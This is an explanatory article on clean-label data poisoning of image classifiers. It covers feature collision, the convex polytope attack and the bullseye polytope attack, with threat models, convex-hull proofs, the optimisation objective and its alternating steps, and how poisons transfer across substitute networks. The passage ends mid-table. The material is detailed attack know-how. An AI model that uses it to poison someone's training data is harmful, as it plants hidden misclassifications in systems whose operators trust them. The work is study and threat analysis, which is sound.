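# Convex polytope and bullseye polytope poisoning attacks on unseen image classifiers

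## What are clean-label poisoning attacks on transfer learning?

A clean-label poisoning attack makes an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture. The attacker adds a few altered pictures to the classifier's training data, each with a label that a human checker would accept, hence "clean-label". The convex polytope attack (2019) and the bullseye polytope attack (2020) are clean-label attacks designed for the hard case in which the attacker has never seen the target network.

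Both attacks exploit transfer learning, the practice of starting from a network that somebody else has already trained instead of training one from nothing.

### Transfer learning

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns a picture into a vector, often of a few thousand numbers. The final layer turns that vector into a score for each class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the output for an image x as v·g(x) in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, where g is the feature extractor and v holds the weights of the final layer. The vectors g(x) lie in a space called the feature space.

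In linear transfer learning, also known as linear probing, a user with a new task keeps a pretrained g fixed and trains only a new v. End-to-end transfer learning, or full fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights and updates everything, including g. Across ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on pictures resembling the training data (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on pictures from elsewhere (59% versus 66%). Full fine-tuning changes the features themselves, and changes them more for pictures like the training data than for others, so a poison that an attacker placed carefully in the original feature space can shift during training. Some users train the final layer first and then fine-tune the whole network, which in the same experiments moved the features 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning alone.

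Reuse of this kind is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces large family trees of fine-tuned models among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share them. Models made by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of downloads there, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Both figures cover all kinds of models, not just image classifiers. In medical imaging, people reuse models because labelled datasets are small and expert annotation is expensive, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025).

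Suppose a small online marketplace wants software that spots prohibited weapons in sellers' photographs. An employee downloads a pretrained network, gathers two thousand pictures of kitchen knives and daggers from the web, checks the labels by eye and trains a new final layer. A competitor of one knife seller wants the marketplace to block that seller's listing. The competitor cannot alter the seller's photograph, but can post pictures of daggers where the employee is likely to find them.

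The seller's photograph is the *target*, the image that the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel. The attacker does not alter it, and it is not in the training set. The marketplace is the *victim*, though researchers also use that word for the model it trains. The competitor starts from ordinary photographs of daggers, the *base images*, and alters each one slightly to produce a *poison*. The employee sees a dagger in each poison and correctly labels it "dagger".

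Attackers commonly cap the change to any single colour value. If b is the base image and p the poison, the cap requires |pᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, also written ‖p − b‖∞ ≤ ε. With colour values running from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each value move by about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A careful viewer may well notice some graininess at that level, but the cap only has to keep the picture recognisable as a dagger.

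### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. In this one, the attacker can add a few poisons to the training set but cannot change anyone else's pictures, interfere with the training code or choose the labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that an attacker who controls labels has a much easier method, which is to insert several examples with the wrong label and let the model learn the mistake. A competitor with that power could label copies of the knife photograph "dagger", but an employee who glanced at the pictures would catch it.

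Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim's network. In the white-box setting of the early attacks on transfer learning, the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, including its weights. This is plausible because the victim may have downloaded a public network that the attacker can download too. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the victim's weights and often does not know the architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers. The attacker trains or downloads *substitute networks*, makes poisons that work on those, and hopes that they also work on the victim's network.

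These labels are looser than those in the government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In that taxonomy, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is "gray-box". A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Some experiments that poisoning papers call "black-box" would be gray-box under this taxonomy, so readers can't tell from the label alone how much the attacker knew.

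The attack succeeds only if the trained model gives the target the attacker's chosen label; any other wrong label counts as a failure. Researchers repeat the attack with many targets, training a new victim model each time, and report the share of trials that succeed as the *attack success rate*. The attacker also wants the model to keep classifying other images correctly, because a large drop in accuracy would prompt the victim to investigate. Misclassifying the target alone would lower accuracy on a 10,000-image test set by only 0.01 percentage points, and the target will probably not be in the test set.

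Targeted poisoning is harder to notice than availability poisoning, which is meant to make a model bad at everything. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a victim can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, but they describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

Backdoor attacks are more similar to the attacks described here, but they require the attacker to control both training data and test images. In BadNets, a backdoor attack from 2017, the attacker stamped a small patch, called a trigger, on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then mislabelled any image that bore the patch. Some backdoor attacks use clean labels, but they still need a trigger in the test image, whereas the competitor in the marketplace example never touches the seller's photograph. This also distinguishes the competitor's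 attack from adversarial examples, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters the picture shown to the finished model.

### Can an attacker reach the training data?

These attacks work only if the poisons get into the training set, which seems a reasonable assumption for large public collections. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a dataset of about five billion pairs of image addresses and captions, whose users download the images themselves. Its download tool can collect 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine, or all five billion in a week on ten, which is too fast for people to inspect them. If a site's owner replaces an image, or a stranger takes over a lapsed domain, later users receive a different image under the old caption unless they check each file against a stored fingerprint of the original. An attacker who swaps images this way leaves the captions unchanged, which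 is very close to the clean-label setting. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

This evidence only partly applies to the polytope attacks, though. Collections of billions of images are mostly used for pretraining, while these attacks need their poisons in the much smaller set that a user gathers for the new task. A few poisons make up a larger share of a small set, but the attacker must guess where one particular person will look for images, and that person may inspect every image.

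Documented incidents are few. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and they list three cases:

- In 2016 users of Twitter corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in an effort to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.
- Attackers submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

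None of the three involved an image classifier, and all three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. The marketplace's employee collects pictures once and trains once, which gives an attacker fewer chances. The ransomware case is similar in that an attacker can supply the examples without supplying the labels, since malware services typically accept files from anyone and get their labels from antivirus software or other outside tools. Vassilev and colleagues use this arrangement to argue that clean-label poisoning is a realistic threat.

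### Feature collision

Suppose, then, that the poisons get in. A correctly labelled dagger has no obvious reason to affect the label of a kitchen knife. Ali Shafahi and colleagues supplied one in 2018, in *Poison Frogs!*, with a method called feature collision. It assumes that the attacker holds the victim's feature extractor f. Given a target t and a base image b, the attacker searches for the image x that minimises

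‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is small when the network assigns x and the target nearly the same feature vector. The second is small when x looks like the base image, and β sets the balance between the two. The formula discourages large pixel changes but doesn't cap them, so it is less strict than the limit ε described above. The resulting image looks like a dagger to a person, but its feature vector is close to the kitchen knife's.

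The victim then trains a new final layer on data that includes the poison p. Because p is labeled "dagger", training pushes w·f(p) above zero, where w is the layer's weights for "dagger" minus its weights for "kitchen knife", and the constant terms are left out because they do not affect the comparison. The target's value w·f(t) can differ from w·f(p) by at most ‖w‖ × ‖f(t) − f(p)‖. If the two feature vectors are nearly equal, that difference is tiny and the target falls on the "dagger" side too. Shafahi and colleagues showed that a single poison can be enough when the feature extractor is frozen and known.

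The argument holds only if the final layer assigns the poison its given label and the poison's features, f(p), are close to the target's features, f(t), in the victim's own feature space. An attacker without the victim's network cannot check the second condition.

### Why a collision in one network can fail in another

In a toy example of the difficulty, each image has two pixels, left and right, with brightness between 0 and 1. Network A computes a single feature, left + 10 × right, while network B computes 10 × left + right. The base image is (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (0.9, 0.5).

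| | Feature in network A | Feature in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Base image (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Target (0.9, 0.5) | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Poison (0.5, 0.54) | 5.9 | 5.54 |

An attacker with access to network A brightens the right pixel by 0.04 and gets a perfect collision with the target. In network B, the same poison moves only one hundredth of the distance to the target, so its features are still nearly identical to those of the base image.

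In real networks, far more images can share the same features. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, which the widely used ResNet-50 network reduces to 2,048 features. Matching the target's features in one network therefore constrains the image very little. The search favours matching images close to the base image, and its formula doesn't include any other network.

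Two networks could still have similar feature spaces, even if their coordinates differ. If one space were a rotated copy of the other, all distances would be the same and the collision would remain. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested for a broader kind of match than rotation. They compared networks of identical architecture trained from different random weights, and checked whether linear combinations of one network's neuron outputs could reproduce the other's. The match was very poor in almost all convolutional layers. By contrast, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used a different measure and argued that networks trained from different starting points share their largest directions of variation, so distances between pictures are similar from one network to the next.

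Recent work suggests that an attacker can expect different networks to agree on which inputs are near one another, but less on how near they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when no real similarity exists. They estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling which inputs corresponded, then corrected for it. After the correction, networks still tended to agree on which inputs were neighbours, but no longer on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but they also found that it weakened as they required a closer match in distances. Both studies rely heavily on comparisons between different kinds of data, such as images and text,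 so two image classifiers may agree more than these results suggest.

*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared image models by counting how many of each picture's 50 nearest neighbours in one model were also among its 50 nearest in others. The overlap varied from picture to picture, and a small predictor given only one model's features could estimate it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 between estimated and measured overlap. Some targets may therefore be harder than others to attack in an unseen network, although the paper did not test attacks.

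The other four studies measured agreement between networks only on ordinary inputs, not on poisons. A poison is an ordinary picture plus a pattern tuned to one network's quirks, so agreement on poisons could easily be worse. Feature collision also needs the distance between poison and target to be close to zero, and this is the kind of agreement that is weakest in the 2026 studies. The polytope attacks require less agreement because they use several poisons, which only have to surround the target in feature space. They also fit those poisons to several substitute networks at once.

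## Why does surrounding a target with poisons change its label?

A linear classifier divides feature space with a flat boundary. If several poisons all lie on the "dagger" side of that boundary, so does every point between them. A target among the poisons therefore also gets the label "dagger", regardless of the boundary's exact position. Zhu and colleagues based the 2019 convex polytope attack on this fact.

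To make "between" exact, let p₁, …, pₖ be the feature vectors of k poisons and t the feature vector of the target. The *convex hull* of the poisons is the set of all weighted averages c₁p₁ + … + cₖpₖ whose weights cᵢ, called *mixing coefficients*, are nonnegative and add up to one. The hull of two points is a line segment, the hull of three points is usually a triangle, and the hull of any finite number of points is a polytope, which gave the attack its name.

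The target t lies in the poisons' convex hull if and only if every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "dagger" also labels t "dagger".

### The proof

In the two-class case, the classifier computes a score s(z) = w·z + b for a feature vector z. It labels the image "dagger" when the score is positive and "kitchen knife" when it is negative.

Suppose that t lies in the hull, so that t = Σcᵢpᵢ. Then

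s(t) = w·(Σcᵢpᵢ) + b = Σcᵢ(w·pᵢ + b) = Σcᵢs(pᵢ).

The middle step distributes b across the poisons, which is valid because the weights add up to one. The target's score is therefore a weighted average of the poisons' scores, so if all the poisons' scores are positive, the target's score is too. The argument holds for any w and b, so the attacker does not need to know the victim's final layer in advance.

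Suppose that t lies outside the hull. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some flat boundary has all the poisons on one side and the target on the other. To construct one, let q be the point of the hull nearest to t, let w = q − t, and place the boundary halfway between q and t, perpendicular to the line joining them. The target then scores −‖q − t‖²/2, and q scores +‖q − t‖²/2. No point in the hull can score lower than q, because a small step from q towards such a point would reach a point of the hull closer to t. Every poison therefore scores at least +‖q − t‖²/2, so this classifier labels the poisons "dagger" and the target "kitchen knife".

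Containment gives the attacker a guarantee, but a target outside the hull can still be misclassified. The proof only shows that some classifier would label it correctly, and the victim's training may produce a different one. Feature collision relies on that possibility, because the hull of a single poison is one point and the target usually lies near it, not on it.

With more than two classes, the classifier picks "dagger" when its score minus each rival's score is positive. Each difference is itself a linear score, so the averaging argument applies to one rival at a time. If "dagger" scores higher than "kitchen knife", "scissors" and every other class on every poison, it also does so on the target. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, prove the same result in a different form. They show that under a linear final layer, the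 region of feature space belonging to any one class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. For a target outside the hull, the two-class construction still works if the constants of all the other classes are low enough that none of them ever scores highest.

### Three poisons in two dimensions

In an example with a two-dimensional feature space, the poisons are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and the target is at (1,1). Only the second poison has a non-zero x, so its coefficient must be 1/4 to match the target's x of 1. The third poison's coefficient is 1/4 by the same reasoning, which leaves 1/2 for the first. The classifier gives each point (x, y) the score 5 − x − y.

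| | Position | Score | Coefficient for the target (1,1) | Coefficient for a target at (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison 1 | (0,0) | 5 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Poison 2 | (4,0) | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Poison 3 | (0,4) | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Weighted total of the scores | | | 3 | −1 |

The target at (1,1) scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which matches the weighted average of the poisons' scores. A victim could train a different final layer, but if that layer gives all three poisons positive scores, it also gives the target a positive score.

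A target at (3,3) lies outside the triangle. The only weights that add up to one and reproduce its position include a negative weight, so the weighted sum is not an average. The more confident the classifier is about the poison at (0,0), the lower this target's score. The construction in the proof gives the score 5 − x − y for (3,3), because the nearest point of the triangle is (2,2) and the boundary x + y = 5 runs halfway between the two points.

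### A target just outside the hull

In practice the poisons rarely contain the target exactly. Some difference r, the *residual*, remains between the target and the best available mixture:

t = Σcᵢpᵢ + r.

Putting this into the score gives

s(t) = Σcᵢs(pᵢ) + w·r.

The target's score is now the weighted average of the poisons' scores plus the classifier's response to the residual. The attack succeeds when this total is positive. The response can't be lower than −‖w‖‖r‖, its value when the residual points straight towards the "kitchen knife" side. If every poison scores at least m, the attack must therefore succeed whenever

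m / ‖w‖ > ‖r‖.

The left side is the distance from the boundary to a poison that scores m, so a target is sure to get the wrong label if every poison's distance from the boundary is greater than the length of the residual. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten does not help the attacker, because it raises the scores and ‖w‖ by the same factor. With several classes, the condition has to hold against each rival class, with w as the difference between the two classes' weights. With a single poison, r is the difference between the poison and the target, and the condition becomes the one for feature collision.

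In the triangle example, m is 1 and ‖w‖ is √2, so the attack can tolerate a residual of up to about 0.71. A target at (2.4, 2.4) is 0.57 from the triangle and scores 0.2, so it still gets the label "dagger". The target at (3, 3) is 1.41 away, which is too far for it to get that label.

This condition assumes that the residual points in the worst direction. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a residual pointing in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 1/45 as much, since √2048 is about 45. But an attacker should not count on a random direction, because the residual is whatever the dagger pictures failed to reproduce about a kitchen knife, and the victim trains the final layer to respond to differences between the two.

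### Fitting the poisons

The proposition only covers classifiers that give every poison its assigned label, so the attack needs training to produce one. A linear classifier with d features can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, as long as the points have no special alignment. The marketplace employee's 2,000 pictures and the five poisons make 2,005 points, fewer than the 2,049 that a linear layer on ResNet-50's 2,048 features can fit.

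Ordinary training also tends to find a classifier that fits the training data. It commonly uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the training error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent with the usual classification losses eventually gives every training point the right label. A victim who stops training early or penalises large weights may leave a few unusual points, such as the poisons, on the wrong side of the boundary.

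If the hull of the pictures labelled "dagger" overlaps the hull of those labelled "kitchen knife", no flat boundary can separate the two groups, so the classifier can't fit every label. That looks like a serious problem for the attacker, whose poisons surround a kitchen knife. If the target also lay among the clean knife pictures, the hulls would overlap at the target, and with perhaps a thousand clean knife pictures and only five poisons, training would probably leave a poison misclassified.

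In a high-dimensional feature space, a target is unlikely to lie inside the convex hull of clean images from its own class. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's last hidden layer has only 64 features, yet every test image lay outside the convex hull of the training set in that layer. Poisons can therefore surround a typical target without their convex hull overlapping that of the target's clean class at that point.

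Clean pictures still affect how much residual the attack can survive. Soudry and colleagues also showed that, after fitting the data, gradient descent slowly turns the boundary towards the *maximum-margin* position, the one furthest from the nearest training points on either side. That boundary crosses the shortest segment between the two classes' hulls at its midpoint. (*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses the same fact to work out the exact weights of linear classifiers trained on image features.)

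In the earlier example, with the target at (3,3), if the victim's only clean picture is a kitchen knife at (6,6), the maximum-margin boundary runs through (4,4), halfway between the knife and the nearest point of the triangle. The target therefore falls on the "dagger" side even though it is outside the hull. If the clean knife is at (3.5, 3.5) instead, the boundary runs through (2.75, 2.75) and the target gets its correct label. When at least one poison is among the pictures nearest to a maximum-margin boundary, as it is here, the margin condition can hold only if the poisons' mixture is closer to the target than any clean knife picture is. In that case, a correctly labelled near-duplicate of the target in the training set makes the attack much harder. If clean dagger pictures are nearer to the boundary than every poison is, the condition can hold even when a knife picture is closer to the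 target than the mixture is.

However, the boundary turns towards the maximum margin very slowly. The training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while the error in the boundary's direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues add that other training methods, such as the optimiser Adam, can lead to a different boundary. These differences don't matter for a target inside the hull, because any boundary that fits the poisons also gives the target their label.

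### A linear last layer

The averaging argument fails when the victim trains something more complicated than a linear layer. In the triangle example, a network with one hidden layer of four simple units can compute the score |x − 1| + |y − 1| − 0.5. The three poisons score 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, but the target at (1,1) scores −0.5, which puts it in a small "kitchen knife" region in the middle of the triangle.

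A victim who adds a hidden layer therefore removes the guarantee, but may not gain much protection. Tětková and colleagues measured how convex the class regions are at different depths of a network. They took pairs of examples that the network put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the segment between them, and ran those points through the remaining layers. In a network that recognises activities from wrist-worn motion sensors, about 80% of the points kept the class at the first of five blocks, and all of them did at the last, as expected from the proof. They also found approximate convexity in image networks. Points between two examples of a class thus tend to keep that class even when the layers above are nonlinear. These were ordinary examples, though, and a few daggers altered to lie among kitchen knives in feature space could behave differently.

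End-to-end transfer learning usually keeps a linear last layer, but the shifting features underneath may stop the poisons from surrounding the target.

### Moving to another network

The attacker arranges the poisons in the feature spaces of substitute networks, but the proposition has to hold in the victim's. The two-pixel example from the discussion of feature collision shows why surrounding a target can transfer better than colliding with it. Network A computes left + 10 × right, network B computes 10 × left + right, and the target's feature is 5.9 in A and 9.5 in B. Suppose the attacker posts two dagger pictures, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.6). Their features are 5.5 and 6.95 in A, and 5.5 and 10.1 in B. The target lies between them in both networks, although the second picture's mixing coefficient is 0.28 in A and 0.87 in B. The target's feature only has to fall within an interval, which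 is a looser requirement than the equality needed for a collision.

That freedom requires more poisons than features. An attacker would need at least 2,049 poisons to give the target room to move in every direction of a 2,048-dimensional space. With only a few poisons, the two networks must be more closely related for the attack to work.

A target inside the hull of the poisons in the substitute's feature space is also inside it in the victim's if an affine map relates the two spaces. Suppose the victim's features equal Az + a, where z is the substitute's feature vector, A is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. This map sends the weighted average Σcᵢpᵢ to the average of the mapped poisons with the same weights, so the target stays inside the hull even if the map stretches some distances enormously. A target inside the hull therefore doesn't need the networks to agree on distances, which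 they do only weakly. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reports that networks differing only in their random starting weights develop different patterns of distances in their deeper layers, but that alone does not rule out an affine map between them.

*Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely such maps can be approximated. It used ten networks with 1,024 to 4,320 features each, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For every pair, the researchers fitted a linear map from one network's features to the other's and passed the mapped features to the second network's final layer. The median relative loss of accuracy was 1.9%, and the worst was 11.6%. Accuracy collapsed when they mapped trained networks' features to those of an untrained network.

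This is encouraging for an attacker, but less so than the accuracy figures suggest. McNeely-White and colleagues point out that high accuracy after mapping doesn't prove that two feature spaces are alike, because for most pairs of networks one can construct a linear map that preserves accuracy perfectly while ignoring the second network's features. They avoided this problem by fitting their maps without labels or final layers. But a mapped picture can still get the right label while landing some distance from the correct position, and that error adds to the residual. All ten networks also learned from the same photographs and classes. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that joining networks with a simple layer works best when their architectures are similar. Wang and colleagues also found poor matches between linear combinations of neurons,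 mostly in convolutional layers, which is a further reason for doubt.

The effect of an imperfect map can be written down. Let uᵢ be the error that the map makes on poison i, and uₜ its error on the target. The residual in the victim's feature space is

Ar + uₜ − Σcᵢuᵢ.

The last term shows an advantage of using several poisons. If five errors have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their average is only 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as each one. If one coefficient is close to 1, the errors hardly cancel, which is one argument for centering the target among the poisons, as bullseye polytope does. But the attacker tunes all the poisons to the same substitutes, so their errors may well point the same way, in which case averaging does little to reduce them.

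### Few poisons in many dimensions

Five poisons have five mixing coefficients, and since these must add up to one, only four can vary freely. For the target to lie exactly inside the poisons' convex hull in a 2,048-dimensional space, the coefficients must satisfy 2,048 equations at once. The hull of five points is at most four-dimensional, so it has no volume in the larger space, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has none in a room. A target can miss it in any of the other 2,044 directions, so the poisons surround the target only in a loose sense.

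Adding ordinary pictures would not solve the problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall in the hull of the earlier ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is 67 million points for 64 dimensions and roughly 10^305 for 2,048. Real features show a similar pattern. Using random subsets of a pretrained ResNet-18's 512 features, the researchers measured how many ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

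An attacker chooses where the poisons go instead of relying on chance. Five pictures contain far more colour values than the 2,048 features to match, so an optimiser can alter the pictures until a mixture of their features comes close to the target. The limit on visible changes restricts how far each poison can move, and every substitute network adds another set of equations. The optimiser can reduce the residual, which is the gap between the mixture and the target, only in networks that the attacker holds, so some residual will almost certainly remain in the victim's network. The target gets the label "dagger" only if the poisons' average score outweighs the classifier's response to that residual.

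## How does the convex polytope attack make poisons for unseen networks?

An attacker without the victim's network cannot check whether the poisons surround the target in that network's feature space. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu and colleagues made poisons that surrounded the target in many substitute networks at once, expecting that they would probably surround it in an unseen network too.

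### The objective

Let xₜ be the target image, x₁, …, xₖ the poisons and b₁, …, bₖ their base images. The attacker holds m substitute networks with feature extractors f₁, …, fₘ, and cᵢⱼ is the mixing coefficient of poison j in network i. As Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues restate it in *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), the attacker looks for the images and coefficients that minimise

(1/2m) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(xₜ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(xₜ)‖²

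under these constraints:

- cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 in every network i
- ‖xⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε for every poison j

The numerator is the squared length of the residual in network i. The constraint on the coefficients keeps the mixture inside the poisons' convex hull. The pixel constraint limits the changes to each dagger image so that it still looks like a dagger. Zhu and colleagues used five poisons, 18 networks and ε = 0.1.

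The denominator stops networks with large feature values from dominating. Suppose the target's feature vector has length 30 in one network, with a residual of 3, and length 2 in another, with a residual of 1. The squared residuals are 9 and 1, so without the division the optimiser would work mostly on the first network, where the fit is already good. After the division the terms are 0.01 and 0.25. The scaled residual is still a rough measure, because the target's label depends on how the residual compares with the poisons' distance from the victim's boundary, which the objective doesn't include.

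The objective also leaves out the victim's training, so it takes far less computation than the full problem. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning as two nested optimisations, in which the attacker adjusts the images to get a certain model, and the model results from the victim's training on those images. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through the whole training run. MetaPoison approximates it by simulating a few training steps. *Witches' Brew* puts the computation for MetaPoison with 24 networks at the equivalent of nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. Zhu and colleagues could replace the inner optimisation with geometry because a victim who freezes the feature extractor trains only a linear layer, and the hull proposition covers every linear layer that fits the poisons.

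### Why each network has its own coefficients

Only the attacker uses the coefficients. The victim receives just the images, so it is enough that some suitable set of coefficients exists in the victim's feature space. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the coefficients differ from network to network. In the two-pixel example, the second poison's coefficient has to be 0.28 in network A and 0.87 in network B, so no shared value fits both. A shared value of 0.5, for example, would miss the target by about 0.3 in A and 1.7 in B.

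Feature collision is much more demanding. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built a version of it for several poisons and networks, which minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(xⱼ) − fᵢ(xₜ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(xₜ)‖².

Feature collision requires every poison to match the target's features in every network. If a network has one feature, with the target at 5 and two poisons at 2 and 8, the squared distances from the poisons to the target add up to 18, but the convex polytope objective is already zero because the target is halfway between the poisons.

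Counting equations suggests why an exact mixture is easier to achieve than an exact collision. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 colour values. If each of 18 networks had 512 features, an exact collision would impose 9,216 equations on each poison, three times as many as it has colour values. An exact mixture would impose 9,216 equations on all five poisons together, which have 15,360 colour values and 72 free coefficients. The count is only a rough guide because the networks are nonlinear and the cap restricts every pixel. Some of the substitutes also had more features (ResNet-50 has 2,048), so the attacker should expect an approximate fit.

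Zhu and colleagues described their multi-network collision attack as a special case of the polytope attack with equal coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues disagree, because the collision formula pulls each poison towards the target separately, while the polytope formula only constrains their mixture. The polytope objective is zero when all the poisons collide with the target, but it can also be zero when they don't all collide. Pulling every poison to the target can also leave visible patterns in the images.

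In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the polytope attack succeeded more often than feature collision, especially in the black-box setting. The comparison may not be fair, because the two attacks limited pixel changes differently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that the polytope attack put a hard cap on these changes, whereas feature collision penalized them.

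### Alternating between coefficients and images

With the images held still, fitting the coefficients is a well-behaved problem: find the point of the poisons' hull nearest to the target. Finding the images is harder, because a small change to a pixel passes through many nonlinear layers. The attack alternates between the two, repeating these steps 4,000 times:

1. Hold the images fixed and find the best coefficients for each network separately.
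2. Hold the coefficients fixed and change the poisons' pixels slightly, in the direction that most reduces the objective.
3. Bring any colour value that has moved more than ε from its base image back to the limit.

The coefficients need refitting every time because moving the images changes which mixture comes closest to the target.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons for a single target. Fitting the coefficients took about 15 of those hours, even though each network has only five coefficients and the images have thousands of pixels. They traced the delay to two operations in the fitting. After each small adjustment, the program checks whether the new coefficients are an improvement, and if so, it projects them back onto the set of non-negative weights that add up to one.

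They thought that checking less often might speed this up, but left the program unchanged to keep their comparison fair. A specialised solver could probably save more time. The best coefficients in a network depend only on the inner products among six feature vectors, those of the five poisons and the target, so the solver could compute these roughly twenty numbers once and then ignore the thousands of features. Much of the 15 hours therefore seems to be due to this particular program, not the convex polytope idea.

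### The substitute networks

The 18 substitutes came from six architectures: SENet-18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-29, DPN-92, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet. The attacker trained each architecture three times, with a different dropout rate each time. Poisons that rely on a peculiarity of ResNet-50 will probably leave a large residual on the other five architectures, so the optimiser has to change them.

Aghakhani and colleagues reused this set-up and tested the poisons on eight victims. Six had the same architectures as the substitutes but different random starting weights. The other two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, had new architectures, though ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The attacker also knew which photographs the victim's feature extractor was trained on, and trained the substitutes on the same ones. When the substitutes were trained on entirely different photographs, both polytope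 attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Unseen networks therefore vary widely in how hard they are to attack, and an employee who downloads a network trained on a private collection would be a harder target than most of these victims.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. People normally turn it off after training, but Zhu and colleagues left it on in the substitute networks while making the poisons, at rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. At a rate of 0.2, about a fifth of the units in a dropout layer are off at any moment, and the selection changes each time. The same picture therefore gets a slightly different feature vector each time, and the 18 stored networks behave like a much larger collection. A poison that matches the target only through a few particular units will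 fail whenever those units are off.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, tested a similar idea on adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a trained network. Using one trained Inception v3 network and the stronger of their two attack methods, they fooled other networks 13.7% of the time. Applying dropout throughout the network, with a new random selection at each of ten steps, raised this to 17.6% without extra computation. Using 100 selections raised it to 28.3% but took ten times as much computation. When they kept one random selection for the whole attack, the rate fell to 5.6%, so the gain came from varying the selection rather than from dropout itself.

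Li and colleagues also found in early trials that turning on a network's existing dropout layers did not help, and that they had to add dropout to every block. The placement of dropout layers may also affect how much they help a polytope attacker. This finding may not carry over, though, because Zhu and colleagues trained their substitutes with dropout, while Li and colleagues added it to networks that were already trained.

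Dropout variants of one network share an architecture and most of their learned weights, so Aghakhani and colleagues say dropout provides only some of the diversity of a larger ensemble. They also found that averaging several random draws at each step did not help the convex polytope attack.

### From many networks to one more

The argument that the poisons will work on unseen networks is inductive. If five poison images surround the target in 18 different feature spaces, the arrangement probably reflects something that image networks have in common, and a nineteenth network probably has it too. No theorem supports extending the pattern to a new network, because the hull proposition applies to each feature space separately.

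The two-pixel example shows how the induction works and how it can fail. The poisons are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.6), the target is (0.9, 0.5), and the attacker has only networks A and B.

| Network | Feature | Poison 1 | Poison 2 | Target | Target between the poisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left + 10 × right | 5.5 | 6.95 | 5.9 | Yes |
| B | 10 × left + right | 5.5 | 10.1 | 9.5 | Yes |
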